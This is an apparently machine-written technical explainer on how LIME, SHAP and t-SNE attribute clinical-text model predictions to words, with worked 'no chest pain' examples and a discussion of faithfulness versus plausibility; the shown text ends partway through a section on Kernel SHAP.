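# LIME, SHAP and t-SNE on clinical text: what they show about medical language models and how far clinicians can rely on them

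## Clinical text models and what an explanation of them should do

LIME, SHAP and t-SNE are three methods for examining machine-learning models that are too complicated to understand by reading their internals. Medical researchers apply them to models of clinical text, the free text that staff write during care, such as admission notes, discharge summaries and radiology reports. Such a model might estimate a patient's chance of dying within a month or pick the diagnosis codes for a hospital stay, often giving only a number or label. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) score words by their estimated contribution to one such output. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) draws a map of how a model arranges many words, notes or patients. How far clinicians can rely on the results depends on the text, the model and what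 they expect an explanation to do.

### What clinical text looks like

Clinicians write notes quickly and for colleagues, so they use a lot of shorthand. Harshe, Soistmann and Goodman (2026), in *No BLT*, quote a progress note that lists "PAD, CKD, HTN, HLD, DM, CAD w/ prior CABG 20yrs ago". This patient has peripheral arterial disease, chronic kidney disease, high blood pressure, high blood lipids, diabetes and coronary artery disease, and had bypass surgery twenty years ago. The same abbreviation can have several meanings. "CP" can mean chest pain, cerebral palsy or cleft palate, and Harshe and colleagues mention a patient whose cleft palate was mistaken for cerebral palsy for four years. The amount of shorthand varies a lot with the hospital and the type of note. *Diagnosis decoded* reports that abbreviations make up 14.5% of the words in the diagnosis sections of German discharge summaries,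 while Harshe and colleagues cite a figure of 30–50% for acronyms in admission notes at one urban academic hospital.

Notes also record what the patient does not have, in many wordings. *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection* gives the variants "No chest pain", "patient denies chest pain" and "chest pain not present". *Text Mining of Adverse Events in Clinical Trials* describes an older neural classifier that flagged chest pain and breathlessness as adverse events in a sentence that ruled both out.

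*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined 104 million notes from one American health system and found that 50.1% of the words repeated earlier text about the same patient. The study counted only exact runs of ten words, so this figure excludes paraphrased repetition. The median note had 62 words, and the median physician's note had 294. Discharge summaries are much longer, averaging 1,803 words in the training data of *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025). Those summaries come from MIMIC, a family of public, de-identified record datasets from a Boston hospital that most open research on clinical text uses. The typical document used in research is therefore much longer than the typical note.

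A model's predictions are easier to explain when its input is a table of lab values rather than clinical text. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a heart-disease dataset with eleven columns, in which "cholesterol" means the same thing in every row. It also describes an imaginary patient whose risk is 15% against an average of 10%, and divides the five extra percentage points into +2 for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for current medication, figures that a cardiologist can dispute.

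An 1,800-word note has no such columns. The word "pain" makes no fixed contribution, because "denies" two words earlier reverses it. A diagnosis that appears in three paragraphs can strongly affect the model's output and still score near zero under a method that deletes one mention at a time, because the other two mentions carry the same information. Deleting words also leaves text that no doctor would write, so the model's response to it may be a poor guide to how the model handles real notes.

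### One short note as a model receives it

Take an invented note:

> 72M w/ COPD, denies CP. CXR: RLL consolidation. Home on abx.

A 72-year-old man with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease reports no chest pain. His chest X-ray shows consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid, typical of pneumonia) in the right lower lobe, and he goes home on antibiotics.

Before a model can process clinical text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. General-purpose vocabularies handle medical terms badly. *Specialised or Generic?* (Warr, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows a general-purpose tokenizer splitting "consolidation" into cons-olid-ation, while one built from radiology reports keeps the word whole. The general-purpose tokenizer averaged 2.7 tokens per word. A fragment like "olid" means nothing to a doctor on its own, so anyone who wants a score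 for a whole word has to combine the scores of its fragments.

The model then replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers adjusted during training (512 per token in the small models that Warr and colleagues built). "CP" starts with the same list in every note. Each layer mixes in information from the surrounding tokens, so the list for "CP" after "denies" becomes different from the list after "severe". A whole note can also have an embedding. BERT-type models place a marker in front of the text, and the marker's final list serves as a summary of the note. The individual numbers in an embedding rarely correspond to anything a doctor could name.

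### Classifiers and generative models

A classifier reads a text and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels. Many current ones start from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or from a medical descendant such as ClinicalBERT, which had further training on MIMIC notes. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on labelled examples of the task at hand. The last step can be very plain. El Khettari, Barthet and colleagues (2026), in *Is Clinical Text Enough?*, took 2,254 hospital stays for heart failure in Paris and trained a linear classifier on each note's embedding to predict death within three months of discharge. In symbols,

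$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is the note's embedding, $w$ and $b$ are weights learned in training, and $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. All the difficulty sits in $h$, which comes out of a network with many millions of parameters.

Ordinary BERT models accept at most 512 tokens. *Towards BERT-based Automatic ICD Coding* (2021) gives the mean length of a MIMIC discharge summary as 2,740 tokens, so these models can process less than a fifth of an average summary in one pass. Developers truncate the text, split it into chunks and combine the results, or use newer models such as *BioClinical ModernBERT* (Sounack, Davis and colleagues, 2025), which accepts 8,192 tokens. Truncation matters for explanations too, because the words cut from the text cannot have influenced the model's output.

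A generative model is a large language model that answers in free text. Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Token to Token Pair*, set out how it makes a clinical prediction. The patient's record, written out as text, goes in together with a question such as "What is the discharge diagnosis?", and the model produces its answer $g_1, \dots, g_K$ one token at a time:

$$p(g_1,\dots,g_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(g_k \mid x, g_1,\dots,g_{k-1}),$$

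where $x$ is the record plus the question. A separate step then pulls the prediction out of the generated text. The model can write a justification in the same breath, though nothing in the formula ties that justification to whatever produced the answer. For LIME and SHAP the practical difference is that a classifier supplies one obvious number to explain, while a generative model supplies a probability for every token it writes.

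Neither kind of model has made the other redundant. Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, tested how well models pick out clinical terms from Japanese case reports, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. The best open-weight generative model without task training scored 0.337, while fine-tuned BERT models scored about 0.84. After fine-tuning, the larger generative models overtook BERT, scoring 0.88 to 0.91. Results on predicting death are less one-sided. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, compared models at predicting death within 30 days of discharge from long MIMIC notes. GPT-4, now several generations old, scored 0.32 without task training, while a fine-tuned ClinicalBERT scored 0.26. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) reports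 that frontier models give realistic survival estimates without task training but generally do worse than models built for the task.

Clinicians are more likely to encounter a generative model as an assistant. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes one in the record system of a European university hospital. In five months, 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations with it, mostly to find information and get help with documentation. Most of that work has no fixed label that a word score could explain.

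### Kinds of explanation

Some models need no separate explanation, and researchers call them interpretable by design. A logistic regression on a few dozen clinical variables, for example, is defined by its coefficients, one per variable. LIME, SHAP and t-SNE provide post-hoc explanations, which come from a separate procedure run on a trained model.

The line between interpretable and post-hoc methods is not always clear. Many papers treat attention weights, which set how much each token in a BERT-type model draws on the others, as a built-in explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point to experiments that cast doubt on this, and argue that claims of inherent interpretability should be tested like any other. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *From Explainable to Interpretable Deep Learning for Natural Language Processing in Healthcare*,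 reviewed 42 papers and counted 29 uses of interpretable methods and 15 of post-hoc ones, but eleven of the 29 were attention. Counting attention as post-hoc would reverse the majority, with 18 uses of interpretable methods and 26 of post-hoc ones.

Explanations also differ in scope. Some show why a model made a particular prediction for one patient, while others describe how the model behaves across patients and can expose faults that no single case reveals. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a risk model that learned to treat asthma as protective because patients with asthma received more aggressive care. A doctor who read explanations only for patients without asthma might never have noticed this. Huang and colleagues reviewed 37 papers that used methods they class as local, meaning tied to particular inputs, and five that used global methods.

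LIME returns a short list of words from one text, each with a weight taken from a simple surrogate model that imitates the real one near that text. SHAP returns a score for every word or token, and the scores add up to the difference between this prediction and a baseline prediction. t-SNE returns a two-dimensional map on which items with similar embeddings tend to land close together. Huang and colleagues classify t-SNE as a local method, which is misleading here. It preserves local neighbourhoods among points, but it does not explain individual predictions, and it can map a model's embeddings even if the model has made no predictions.

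### Four tests that come apart

An explanation method is stable if it gives the same explanation for the same or nearly the same input. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used to reach its output, plausible if it agrees with what a human expert would point to, and useful if people who see it make better decisions than people who do not.

Now return to the man with pneumonia, and suppose that a classifier estimates his chance of dying within 30 days. The hospital's palliative-care team writes its notes on a template that opens with a row of asterisks. In training, the classifier has picked up that asterisks go with death. A junior doctor borrows the template for this patient, and the estimate comes out at 61%. Someone tries a few altered copies of the note:

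| Copy of the note | Estimated chance of death |
|---|---|
| Complete, with the asterisks | 61% |
| Without "COPD" and "consolidation" | 60% |
| Without the asterisks | 7% |

An explanation that highlights "COPD" and "consolidation" is wrong about the model, whose output barely changes when those words are removed. It is still plausible, because a lung specialist would have picked the same words, and it is stable if the method picks them on every run. It could do harm by giving the doctor a plausible reason to believe a worthless 61%. An explanation that highlights the asterisks is faithful, even though it looks absurd. Jacovi and Goldberg describe one realistic way to produce plausible explanations that may not be faithful. A separate text generator trained on explanations that people have written will learn to produce what people find convincing, with no guarantee that the model being explained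 reasoned that way.

The asterisks are invented, but Mu and Chen treat templates, separators and boilerplate as a real hazard in hospital notes. Before fine-tuning, they broke the pretrained models' internal numbers into thousands of simpler features and had a language model label each one. Then, while fine-tuning the models to predict death, they suppressed the features consistently labelled as artefacts of formatting or de-identification. In one ClinicalBERT set-up, the chance that the model gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived rose from 0.832 to 0.858. Suppressing an equal number of mortality-related features made predictions worse. This is decent evidence that the model had relied on layout, though the gain is modest and uneven. With Clinical-Longformer, a model for longer notes, three of the four main set-ups ended slightly below ordinary fine-tuning on the same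 measure. All the notes came from one hospital, so the experiment could not show what happens when the template changes.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would perform better with this system because the highlighted punctuation would warn them of bad predictions, but every highlight would misrepresent how the model works. They conclude that neither user performance nor expert approval can measure faithfulness. Experts judge plausibility, meaning whether the highlighted words make sense. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can convince people even when the prediction is wrong.

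If two nearly identical notes get the same prediction but very different explanations, at least one explanation is suspect. Stability is only weak evidence of faithfulness, though, because a method that always highlighted the longest word would be perfectly stable. The usual direct test of faithfulness, shown in the table, is to erase the highlighted words and see whether the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against classifying explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful, since any explanation simpler than the model will misdescribe it somewhere. They instead ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or type of input.

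### Who wants what

A clinician deciding whether to act on a prediction for one patient needs a faithful explanation of that prediction, short enough to check against the chart. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may serve her worse than none. A developer looking for errors finds implausible explanations useful because they can reveal faults, such as a model's reliance on a row of asterisks. He also needs to see patterns across thousands of notes, which whole-model explanations and maps can show.

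Medical coders tag each hospital stay with codes for its diagnoses and procedures. *Towards BERT-based Automatic ICD Coding* uses MIMIC data with about 13 codes per discharge summary, out of nearly 9,000 possible codes. A coder checking a suggested code wants the passage that justifies it. If the highlighted sentence documents the diagnosis, the code is valid regardless of what the model relied on, so coders mainly need explanations to be plausible.

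Regulators want explanations that help them hold someone accountable. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, trace the legal demand for explanations to the "right to explanation" in the European Union's data protection law, which they read as requiring a system to justify specific decisions. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act as calling for providers to disclose a system's use, purpose and limitations. Word scores for one patient add very little to that kind of disclosure.

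## LIME: how it scores words and what has been proved about it

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME with a medical example. A model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. A doctor can dispute the items on this list. The example treats "no fatigue" as one item, but LIME's standard software for text splits a note at spaces and punctuation, so it scores "no" and "fatigue" separately even though the finding depends on both words together.

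### How LIME computes the scores

LIME needs no access to a model's internals. It feeds the model thousands of damaged copies of a note and fits a simple formula to the predictions that come back. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, lay out the standard text version:

1. List the distinct words in the note. Call their number $d$.
2. Make altered copies. For each copy, draw a random number between 1 and $d$, pick that many distinct words at random, and delete them wherever they occur.
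3. Run the model on every copy and record the probability it returns for the label in question.
4. Give each copy a weight that falls as more words go missing.
5. Fit a linear surrogate model, which estimates the model's output from the presence or absence of each word.
6. Show the words with the largest coefficients. The coefficients are the attribution scores.

The weight in step 4 depends only on $t$, the share of the distinct words that the copy has lost:

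$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth $\nu$ sets how fast the weight falls. The documentation of lime, the method's official Python package, lists the defaults as 5,000 copies, ten words in the final explanation and a bandwidth of 25, which equals $\nu = 0.25$ here because the code multiplies distances by 100. With that bandwidth, a copy missing a tenth of its words gets a weight of 0.98, a copy missing half gets 0.50, and a copy missing nine-tenths gets 0.02. The "local" in LIME's name therefore covers a fairly wide range of copies, since one missing half its vocabulary still counts half as much as an intact note.

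Step 5 is a weighted regression. LIME chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the model's probability for copy $i$, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 if that copy keeps word $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The last term is a small penalty on large coefficients. By default $\lambda = 1$, which hardly matters next to a sum over 5,000 copies.

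Deleting every occurrence of a word at once prevents repeated mentions of a diagnosis from hiding its effect on the prediction, unless the note also calls the disease by another name. The same rule causes problems with negation. In a note that reads "No fever. No cough. No chest pain.", deleting "no" turns three denials into three complaints. The package has a second mode that scores each position in the text separately and replaces removed words with a mask. According to the documentation, this mode is only for classifiers that use word order. BERT-type models do, so by the package's own advice the default is the wrong setting for them.

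Deletion also shortens the text. If a discharge summary exceeds a BERT model's 512-token limit, deleting words near the start moves later text into the part the model reads. Words that had no influence on the original prediction can then get nonzero scores.

### "No chest pain"

Suppose a classifier estimates the risk of a heart attack from the three-word note "no chest pain". Deleting words gives eight possible copies, including the intact note and the empty one. The table shows the classifier's risk estimate for each copy next to the estimate from a simplified LIME that uses every copy once with equal weight.

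| Words kept | Model | LIME's surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | 0.175 |
| no | 0.10 | −0.050 |
| chest | 0.20 | 0.350 |
| pain | 0.30 | 0.350 |
| no, chest | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| no, pain | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| chest, pain | 0.80 | 0.525 |
| no, chest, pain | 0.10 | 0.300 |

With equal weights and no penalty, the regression reduces to averages. The score for a word is the mean prediction over the four copies that keep it, minus the mean over the four that don't. For "no" that gives

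$$\frac{0.10+0.20+0.10+0.10}{4}-\frac{0.10+0.20+0.30+0.80}{4}=0.125-0.350=-0.225.$$

"Chest" and "pain" each come to 0.325 − 0.150 = +0.175, and the intercept is 0.175. The whole surrogate is

$$\text{risk}\approx 0.175-0.225\,[\text{no}]+0.175\,[\text{chest}]+0.175\,[\text{pain}],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not.

These scores describe the model poorly, although a clinician would probably find them plausible because the complaint raises the risk and the denial lowers it. The surrogate puts the full note at 0.30, three times the model's 0.10, and gives the lone word "no" a negative probability. It fails because the effect of "no" on the model's output depends on the other words present. Adding "no" to "chest pain" cuts the risk by 0.70, adding it to "pain" cuts the risk by 0.20, and adding it to "chest" or to an empty note does nothing. A linear surrogate can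 give "no" only one coefficient, in this case the average of the four effects, −0.225, which does not match its effect in any of the copies.

More copies would not help, because the fit already uses every copy that exists. The official package would have a larger error. Its sampler always removes at least one word, so the original note enters the regression only once, as the first of 5,000 rows, and the regression does not force the surrogate to match the model's prediction for that note. For this invented model, the package's default settings give an estimate of about 0.53 for the full note. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, found the same fault on standard non-text benchmarks, where LIME's surrogate systematically failed to reproduce the model's prediction for the case it was explaining. Their own methods require that agreement as a constraint.

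Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, warned that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring the surrogate's fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user. The package returns two such checks: the surrogate's prediction for the original note, which can be compared with the model's, and $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the surrogate accounts for. In the example, $R^2$ is 0.56. A reader who saw that figure and the gap between the two predictions, 0.30 and 0.10, would know to treat the word scores with care.

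### Different copies, different scores

A real note has far too many possible copies to use them all. With 500 distinct words there are $2^{500}$, or about $3 \times 10^{150}$, and LIME draws 5,000. The three-word model shows what an unlucky draw can do. Four copies are the fewest that can fix the surrogate's four numbers, so compare two sets of four:

| Copies used | no | chest | pain |
|---|---|---|---|
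| all words; no+pain; no+chest; chest+pain | −0.70 | 0 | −0.10 |
| none; no; chest; pain | 0 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| all eight | −0.225 | +0.175 | +0.175 |

The model and the note are the same in every row. "Pain" lowers the risk in the first row and raises it in the second, while "no" goes from dominating the explanation to having no effect.

The arithmetic in both rows is correct. The first set starts from the full note and removes one word at a time, and the second starts from an empty note and adds one word at a time. Each surrogate matches its own four copies perfectly, so $R^2$ is 1 in both cases. But a high $R^2$ from too few copies is not evidence that a surrogate is reliable, and both fail on copies they were not fitted to. The first surrogate gives an empty note a risk of 0.90, and the second gives "chest pain" 0.40 where the model gives 0.80.

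For a clinician looking at this patient, the first row is arguably the best of the three, because it gives the effect of "no" (−0.70) in the full note, which is what the model read. However, removing a single word often leaves a decision tree's prediction unchanged. Ribeiro and colleagues found that a related procedure, which greedily removes the most influential words, did much worse than LIME on decision trees for this reason. Random subsets avoid that problem, but they mix in situations that the patient isn't in, such as a note without the word "no".

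The 2016 paper described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because it gives less weight to distant copies. Later work has not supported this claim, and *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) found some instability by default in LIME's explanations of BERT-type classifiers.

One well-known diagnosis of LIME's instability applies to images but not to text. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, compared two runs of LIME on the same picture, with 16,384 copies each, and found an overlap below 0.4, where 1 means identical explanations. They traced this to the weights. For a picture cut into 20 regions, the default image formula gives a copy missing half of them a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Almost every copy then has a negligible effect, and the penalty term drives the scores towards zero. The text formula gives a copy missing half its words a weight of 0.50, so text LIME doesn't have this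 problem at the default bandwidth. Its instability must come from drawing too few copies of a note for a model that is far from linear.

### What Mardaoui and Garreau proved

Mardaoui and Garreau gave the first mathematical analysis of LIME for text. They examined whether LIME finds the words a model uses when the model is simple enough that anyone can see which words those are. If LIME failed this basic test, it would be risky to use on a network with hundreds of millions of parameters.

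They first show that with enough copies the scores settle near a fixed set of values, which depend only on the model, the note and LIME's settings. They then write those values down exactly. The exact expression is messy, but for a wide bandwidth and a note with many distinct words it comes close to

$$\beta_j \approx 3\left(\mathbb{E}[f \mid j \text{ kept}]-\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\mathbb{E}[f \mid k \text{ kept}]\right).$$

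Here $f$ is the model's output on a random copy, and $\mathbb{E}[f \mid j \text{ kept}]$ is its average over the copies that keep word $j$. A word scores high if the model's average output is higher over copies that keep that word than over copies that keep a typical word. If a model is the sum of two others, its LIME scores are the sum of theirs. A random forest is an average of decision trees, so its LIME scores are the average of the trees' scores, apart from sampling noise.

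For linear models, the relevant input is each word's TF-IDF value, which is high for words that are frequent in this document and rare in others. If the model multiplies the TF-IDF value $\phi_j$ by a coefficient $\lambda_j$, LIME's score is roughly $1.36\,\lambda_j\phi_j$. The factor 1.36 is the same for every word, so LIME ranks the words correctly. It differs from 1 because the software rescales the TF-IDF values after each deletion, which raises the values of the remaining words. Mardaoui and Garreau derived this approximation for an infinitely wide bandwidth, but it closely matched 100 runs at the default setting on a restaurant review with 29 distinct words.

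The results are even simpler for small decision trees that check whether given words are present. If the model outputs 1 when a certain word is present and 0 when it isn't, that word gets a score of exactly 1 and all the others get 0. In a slightly larger tree, which outputs 1 if the review contains "food" or both "about" and "everything", all three words get large positive scores and the rest get scores near zero. "Food", at the root of the tree, gets the highest score.

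Both results are consistent with an experiment in the original paper. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, limiting the models to at most ten words per prediction. Using 15,000 copies of each review, LIME recovered over 90% of the words the models had used. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to simple models.

The theory also covers negation, which shows how weak a guarantee of "meaningful" scores can be. Take a model that outputs 1 if a note contains "chest" and "pain" but not "no", and 0 otherwise. This is the rule for "chest and pain" minus the rule for "no, chest and pain", so the scores follow by subtraction. In a long note with a wide bandwidth, Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas give each word about 0.5 under the first rule and about 0.3 under the second. "Chest" and "pain" therefore score about +0.2 each and "no" about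 −0.3. These signs are right, but if the note contains "no", the model outputs 0 whether or not "chest" or "pain" is removed. Neither word is raising this patient's prediction. LIME still gives them +0.2 because "no" is missing from some of the copies it samples, and it would do so even with perfect convergence.

Text LIME lacks a useful guarantee that has been proved for tabular LIME, the version for tables of numbers. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, proved that tabular LIME gives a score of zero, up to sampling noise, to any column that the model ignores. Mardaoui and Garreau tried to prove the same for words and could not, so a small nonzero score on an unexpected word does not prove that the model used it. However, the tabular analysis also found that tabular LIME produces misleading artefacts for models built from decision trees, a type of model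 that text LIME handles well. The theory for text also does not cover the step that cuts the list down to ten words, although nearly every explanation that a clinician sees has been through it.

*Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) describes the text analysis as addressing fidelity, not stability. That is a little harsh, since convergence implies that repeated runs on one note will eventually agree. But the criticism is fair for notes that differ by a few words, because the theorems don't compare them.

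The larger gap is between these simple models and BERT. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, narrowed it by deriving LIME's scores for a classifier with a single layer of attention. Their version of LIME replaces each deleted word with an "unknown" token. To a good approximation, a word's score is then its contribution to the output minus the contribution the unknown token would make. A word that matters can therefore score near zero if the token would contribute about as much. The formula matched LIME's output well on a review with 71 distinct words. Clinical BERT models stack a dozen or more such layers with further non-linear steps between them, and Lopardo and colleagues caution that the approximation errors could build up from layer to layer.

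### The bandwidth can change a word's sign

Mardaoui and Garreau also tested the effect of changing only the bandwidth. In one restaurant review, the word "came" had a negative score at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and they are critical of the default.

The "no chest pain" model does the same thing. If the eight copies are weighted by LIME's formula instead of equally, "pain" scores −0.05 at a bandwidth of 0.15 and +0.08 at 0.25. A narrow bandwidth concentrates the weight on copies missing one word, so the score depends mainly on comparing "no chest" with the full note, where adding "pain" lowers the risk from 0.20 to 0.10. A wider bandwidth gives more weight to copies without "no", where "pain" raises the risk. The two scores describe different neighbourhoods of the same note, and an explanation that shows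 only "pain +0.08" doesn't identify which neighbourhood was used.

This doesn't happen to every word. For the small decision tree with "food", raising the bandwidth from 0.05 to 0.35 changed the scores slightly but not their order. Words that act independently seem fairly safe, but words whose effect depends on their neighbours are exposed, and clinical text has many of these. Narrowing the bandwidth until only near-intact copies count can help, but few random copies are near-intact, so the scores vary more between runs and the penalty term starts to matter, as it does for images.

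### How many copies a long note needs

The convergence theorem comes with a sample size. For a model that returns probabilities, it guarantees that all the scores together lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of their limiting values, with probability at least $1-\eta$, if the number of copies satisfies

$$n \ \ge\ 2^9\cdot 70^4\cdot d^9\, e^{10/\nu^2}\cdot\frac{\log(8d/\eta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Because the required sample grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, doubling that number multiplies the sample by 512. For a note with 500 distinct words, the default bandwidth, a distance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives a required sample of about $10^{107}$ copies, while LIME draws 5,000.

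This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so far fewer copies may be enough. For the three-word note ($d = 3$), the formula still gives more than $10^{86}$ copies, yet only seven different altered copies are possible, and 5,000 draws will produce each of them hundreds of times. Most of the excess comes from the factor $e^{10/\nu^2}$, which is about $10^{69}$ at the default bandwidth regardless of the note's length.

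Mardaoui and Garreau suspect that one step of the proof is looser than necessary, and they conjecture an improvement that would reduce the ninth power to a seventh. In their experiments on a review with 29 distinct words, scores varied widely with 50 copies but were close to the predicted values with 5,000. Increasing the number of distinct words to 52 made no visible difference. A note with 500 distinct words has about ten times as many, so the experiments don't cover it, and the theorem offers no usable assurance for it either.

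Ordinary regression theory gives a rougher but more practical estimate. With 5,000 copies and the default weights, the random error in each score is about 4% of the typical gap between the model and its surrogate. This percentage depends only weakly on the number of distinct words, as long as the copies far outnumber them. If the surrogate is typically off by 0.10, each score will vary by about 0.004 from run to run. That is too small to notice in a short review where one word moves the prediction by 0.3. In a discharge summary, hundreds of words may contribute to one prediction, and many of their true scores will be smaller than 0.004. The top two or three words could then stay the same while the last few of the ten shown change with every run.

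A long note also makes the copies less relevant. LIME draws the number of deleted words evenly between 1 and 500, so only about 100 of the 5,000 copies are missing ten words or fewer, and the average copy is missing 250. The regression is therefore fitted mostly to text with many words missing, and drawing more copies doesn't change that proportion.

Researchers have proposed many variants of LIME to deal with such problems. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) groups the problems into locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency, and notes that reducing one can worsen another. For instance, using more copies makes the scores steadier, but each copy requires another run of the model. For a single note, a simple precaution is to run LIME several times with different random seeds and keep only the words that have the same sign every time. This removes the sampling noise but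 does not change the +0.2 for "chest" and "pain".

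## SHAP: how it divides a prediction among words and what has been proved about it

LIME's surrogate put the risk for "no chest pain" at 0.30 when the model's own estimate was 0.10. SHAP avoids that error because its scores always add up to the model's prediction minus a baseline prediction. In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out how to share a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally, and in 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted his solution to machine learning. SHAP treats the words of a note as the players and the change in the prediction from the baseline as the winnings. For a generative model, the winnings can be the change in the probability of one token of its answer.

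### Sharing out one prediction

Let $v(S)$ be the model's prediction when the note contains only the words in the set $S$, let $N$ be the set of all its words, and let $d$ be their number. The Shapley value of word $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big).$$

The last bracket is the change in the prediction when word $j$ is added to a copy of the note that already has the words in $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those words come before $j$. If the words are put back into an empty note one at a time, each in its original place, the Shapley value of word $j$ is the average change in the prediction when $j$ is added, taken over all possible orders.

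"No chest pain" has six orders. The movements below come from the same eight predictions as in the LIME example:

| Order of arrival | no | chest | pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| no, chest, pain | 0 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| no, pain, chest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| chest, no, pain | 0 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| chest, pain, no | −0.70 | +0.10 | +0.60 |
| pain, no, chest | −0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |
| pain, chest, no | −0.70 | +0.50 | +0.20 |
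| **Average** | **−0.267** | **+0.133** | **+0.133** |

The averages sum to 0, which is the full note's prediction (0.10) minus the empty note's (also 0.10). The simplified LIME weighted each word's four effects equally, and its scores sum to 0.125.

### Four rules that leave one answer

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies four rules:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the full note's prediction minus the empty note's.
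- Symmetry: two words that always have the same effect, whatever other words are present, get the same score.
- Null player: a word that never changes the prediction gets zero.
- Additivity: if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

The example shows why only one division satisfies the rules. The eight predictions are sums of these pieces: 0.10 always, another 0.10 if "chest" is present, 0.20 if "pain" is present, 0.40 if both are, −0.20 if "no" and "pain" are both present, and −0.50 if all three words are. Words outside a piece have no effect on it and get zero, while the words in it are interchangeable and must share it equally. By additivity, each word's total is the sum of its shares, so "chest" gets 0.10 + 0.40/2 − 0.50/3 = 0.133.

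The null-player rule guarantees that SHAP assigns exactly zero to a word the model ignores. Mardaoui and Garreau could not prove this for text LIME. The guarantee holds for exact Shapley values but not necessarily for the approximations that software computes.

### Why "chest" and "pain" score above zero

SHAP splits the 0.40 that "chest" and "pain" jointly add equally between those two words. When "no" is present, SHAP splits the −0.50 that cancels this contribution equally among all three words, so "no" is assigned only a third of the cancellation and the rest goes to "chest" and "pain".

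In half of the orders in the table, "pain" is added before "no", and all of the positive score for "pain" comes from those orders. When "no" is already present, adding "pain" leaves the risk unchanged or lowers it. Half of the possible orders put "pain" before "no" however long the note is, so a longer note doesn't reduce the problem.

As with LIME, a positive score for "pain" does not mean that the word raises this patient's estimated risk. Deleting "pain" from the note raises the estimate from 0.10 to 0.20, and deleting "chest" does not change it.

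Padmanabhan and colleagues write that SHAP is often considered the "gold standard" for explaining individual predictions. But a correct total is a weak check on the individual scores. Three zeros would also sum to 0, as would −0.90, +0.40 and +0.50. Every row of the table has the correct sum too, including the second, where no word appears to matter, so a program that sampled only that order would get the total right even though its explanation was useless.

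### How software approximates the scores

Computing exact Shapley values requires a prediction for every subset of the words, which is infeasible for a real note. Even 62 different words have about $4.6\times10^{18}$ subsets, and making a prediction for each would take 146 million years at a thousand predictions per second.

Random sampling is one way around this. *TabSHAP* (2026), a method for language models that read table rows as text, uses it and describes the result as a tractable proxy for the full Shapley values.

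Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose approximation, fits a linear surrogate to altered copies as LIME does, with two changes. The surrogate must match the model exactly on the full note and the empty one, and each other copy gets the weight

$$\pi(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

If the regression uses every copy, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. For three words, the formula gives the six partial copies equal weight, and the regression returns −0.267, +0.133 and +0.133. The surrogate now matches the model on the full note, but it is still a linear approximation elsewhere. For "chest pain", it gives 0.37 and the model gives 0.80.

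In a note with 500 distinct words, Kernel SHAP puts about 22% of its total weight on copies missing ten words or fewer, while LIME draws only 2% of its copies from that range. But Kernel SHAP puts another 22% on copies that keep ten words or fewer, which hardly resemble a note.

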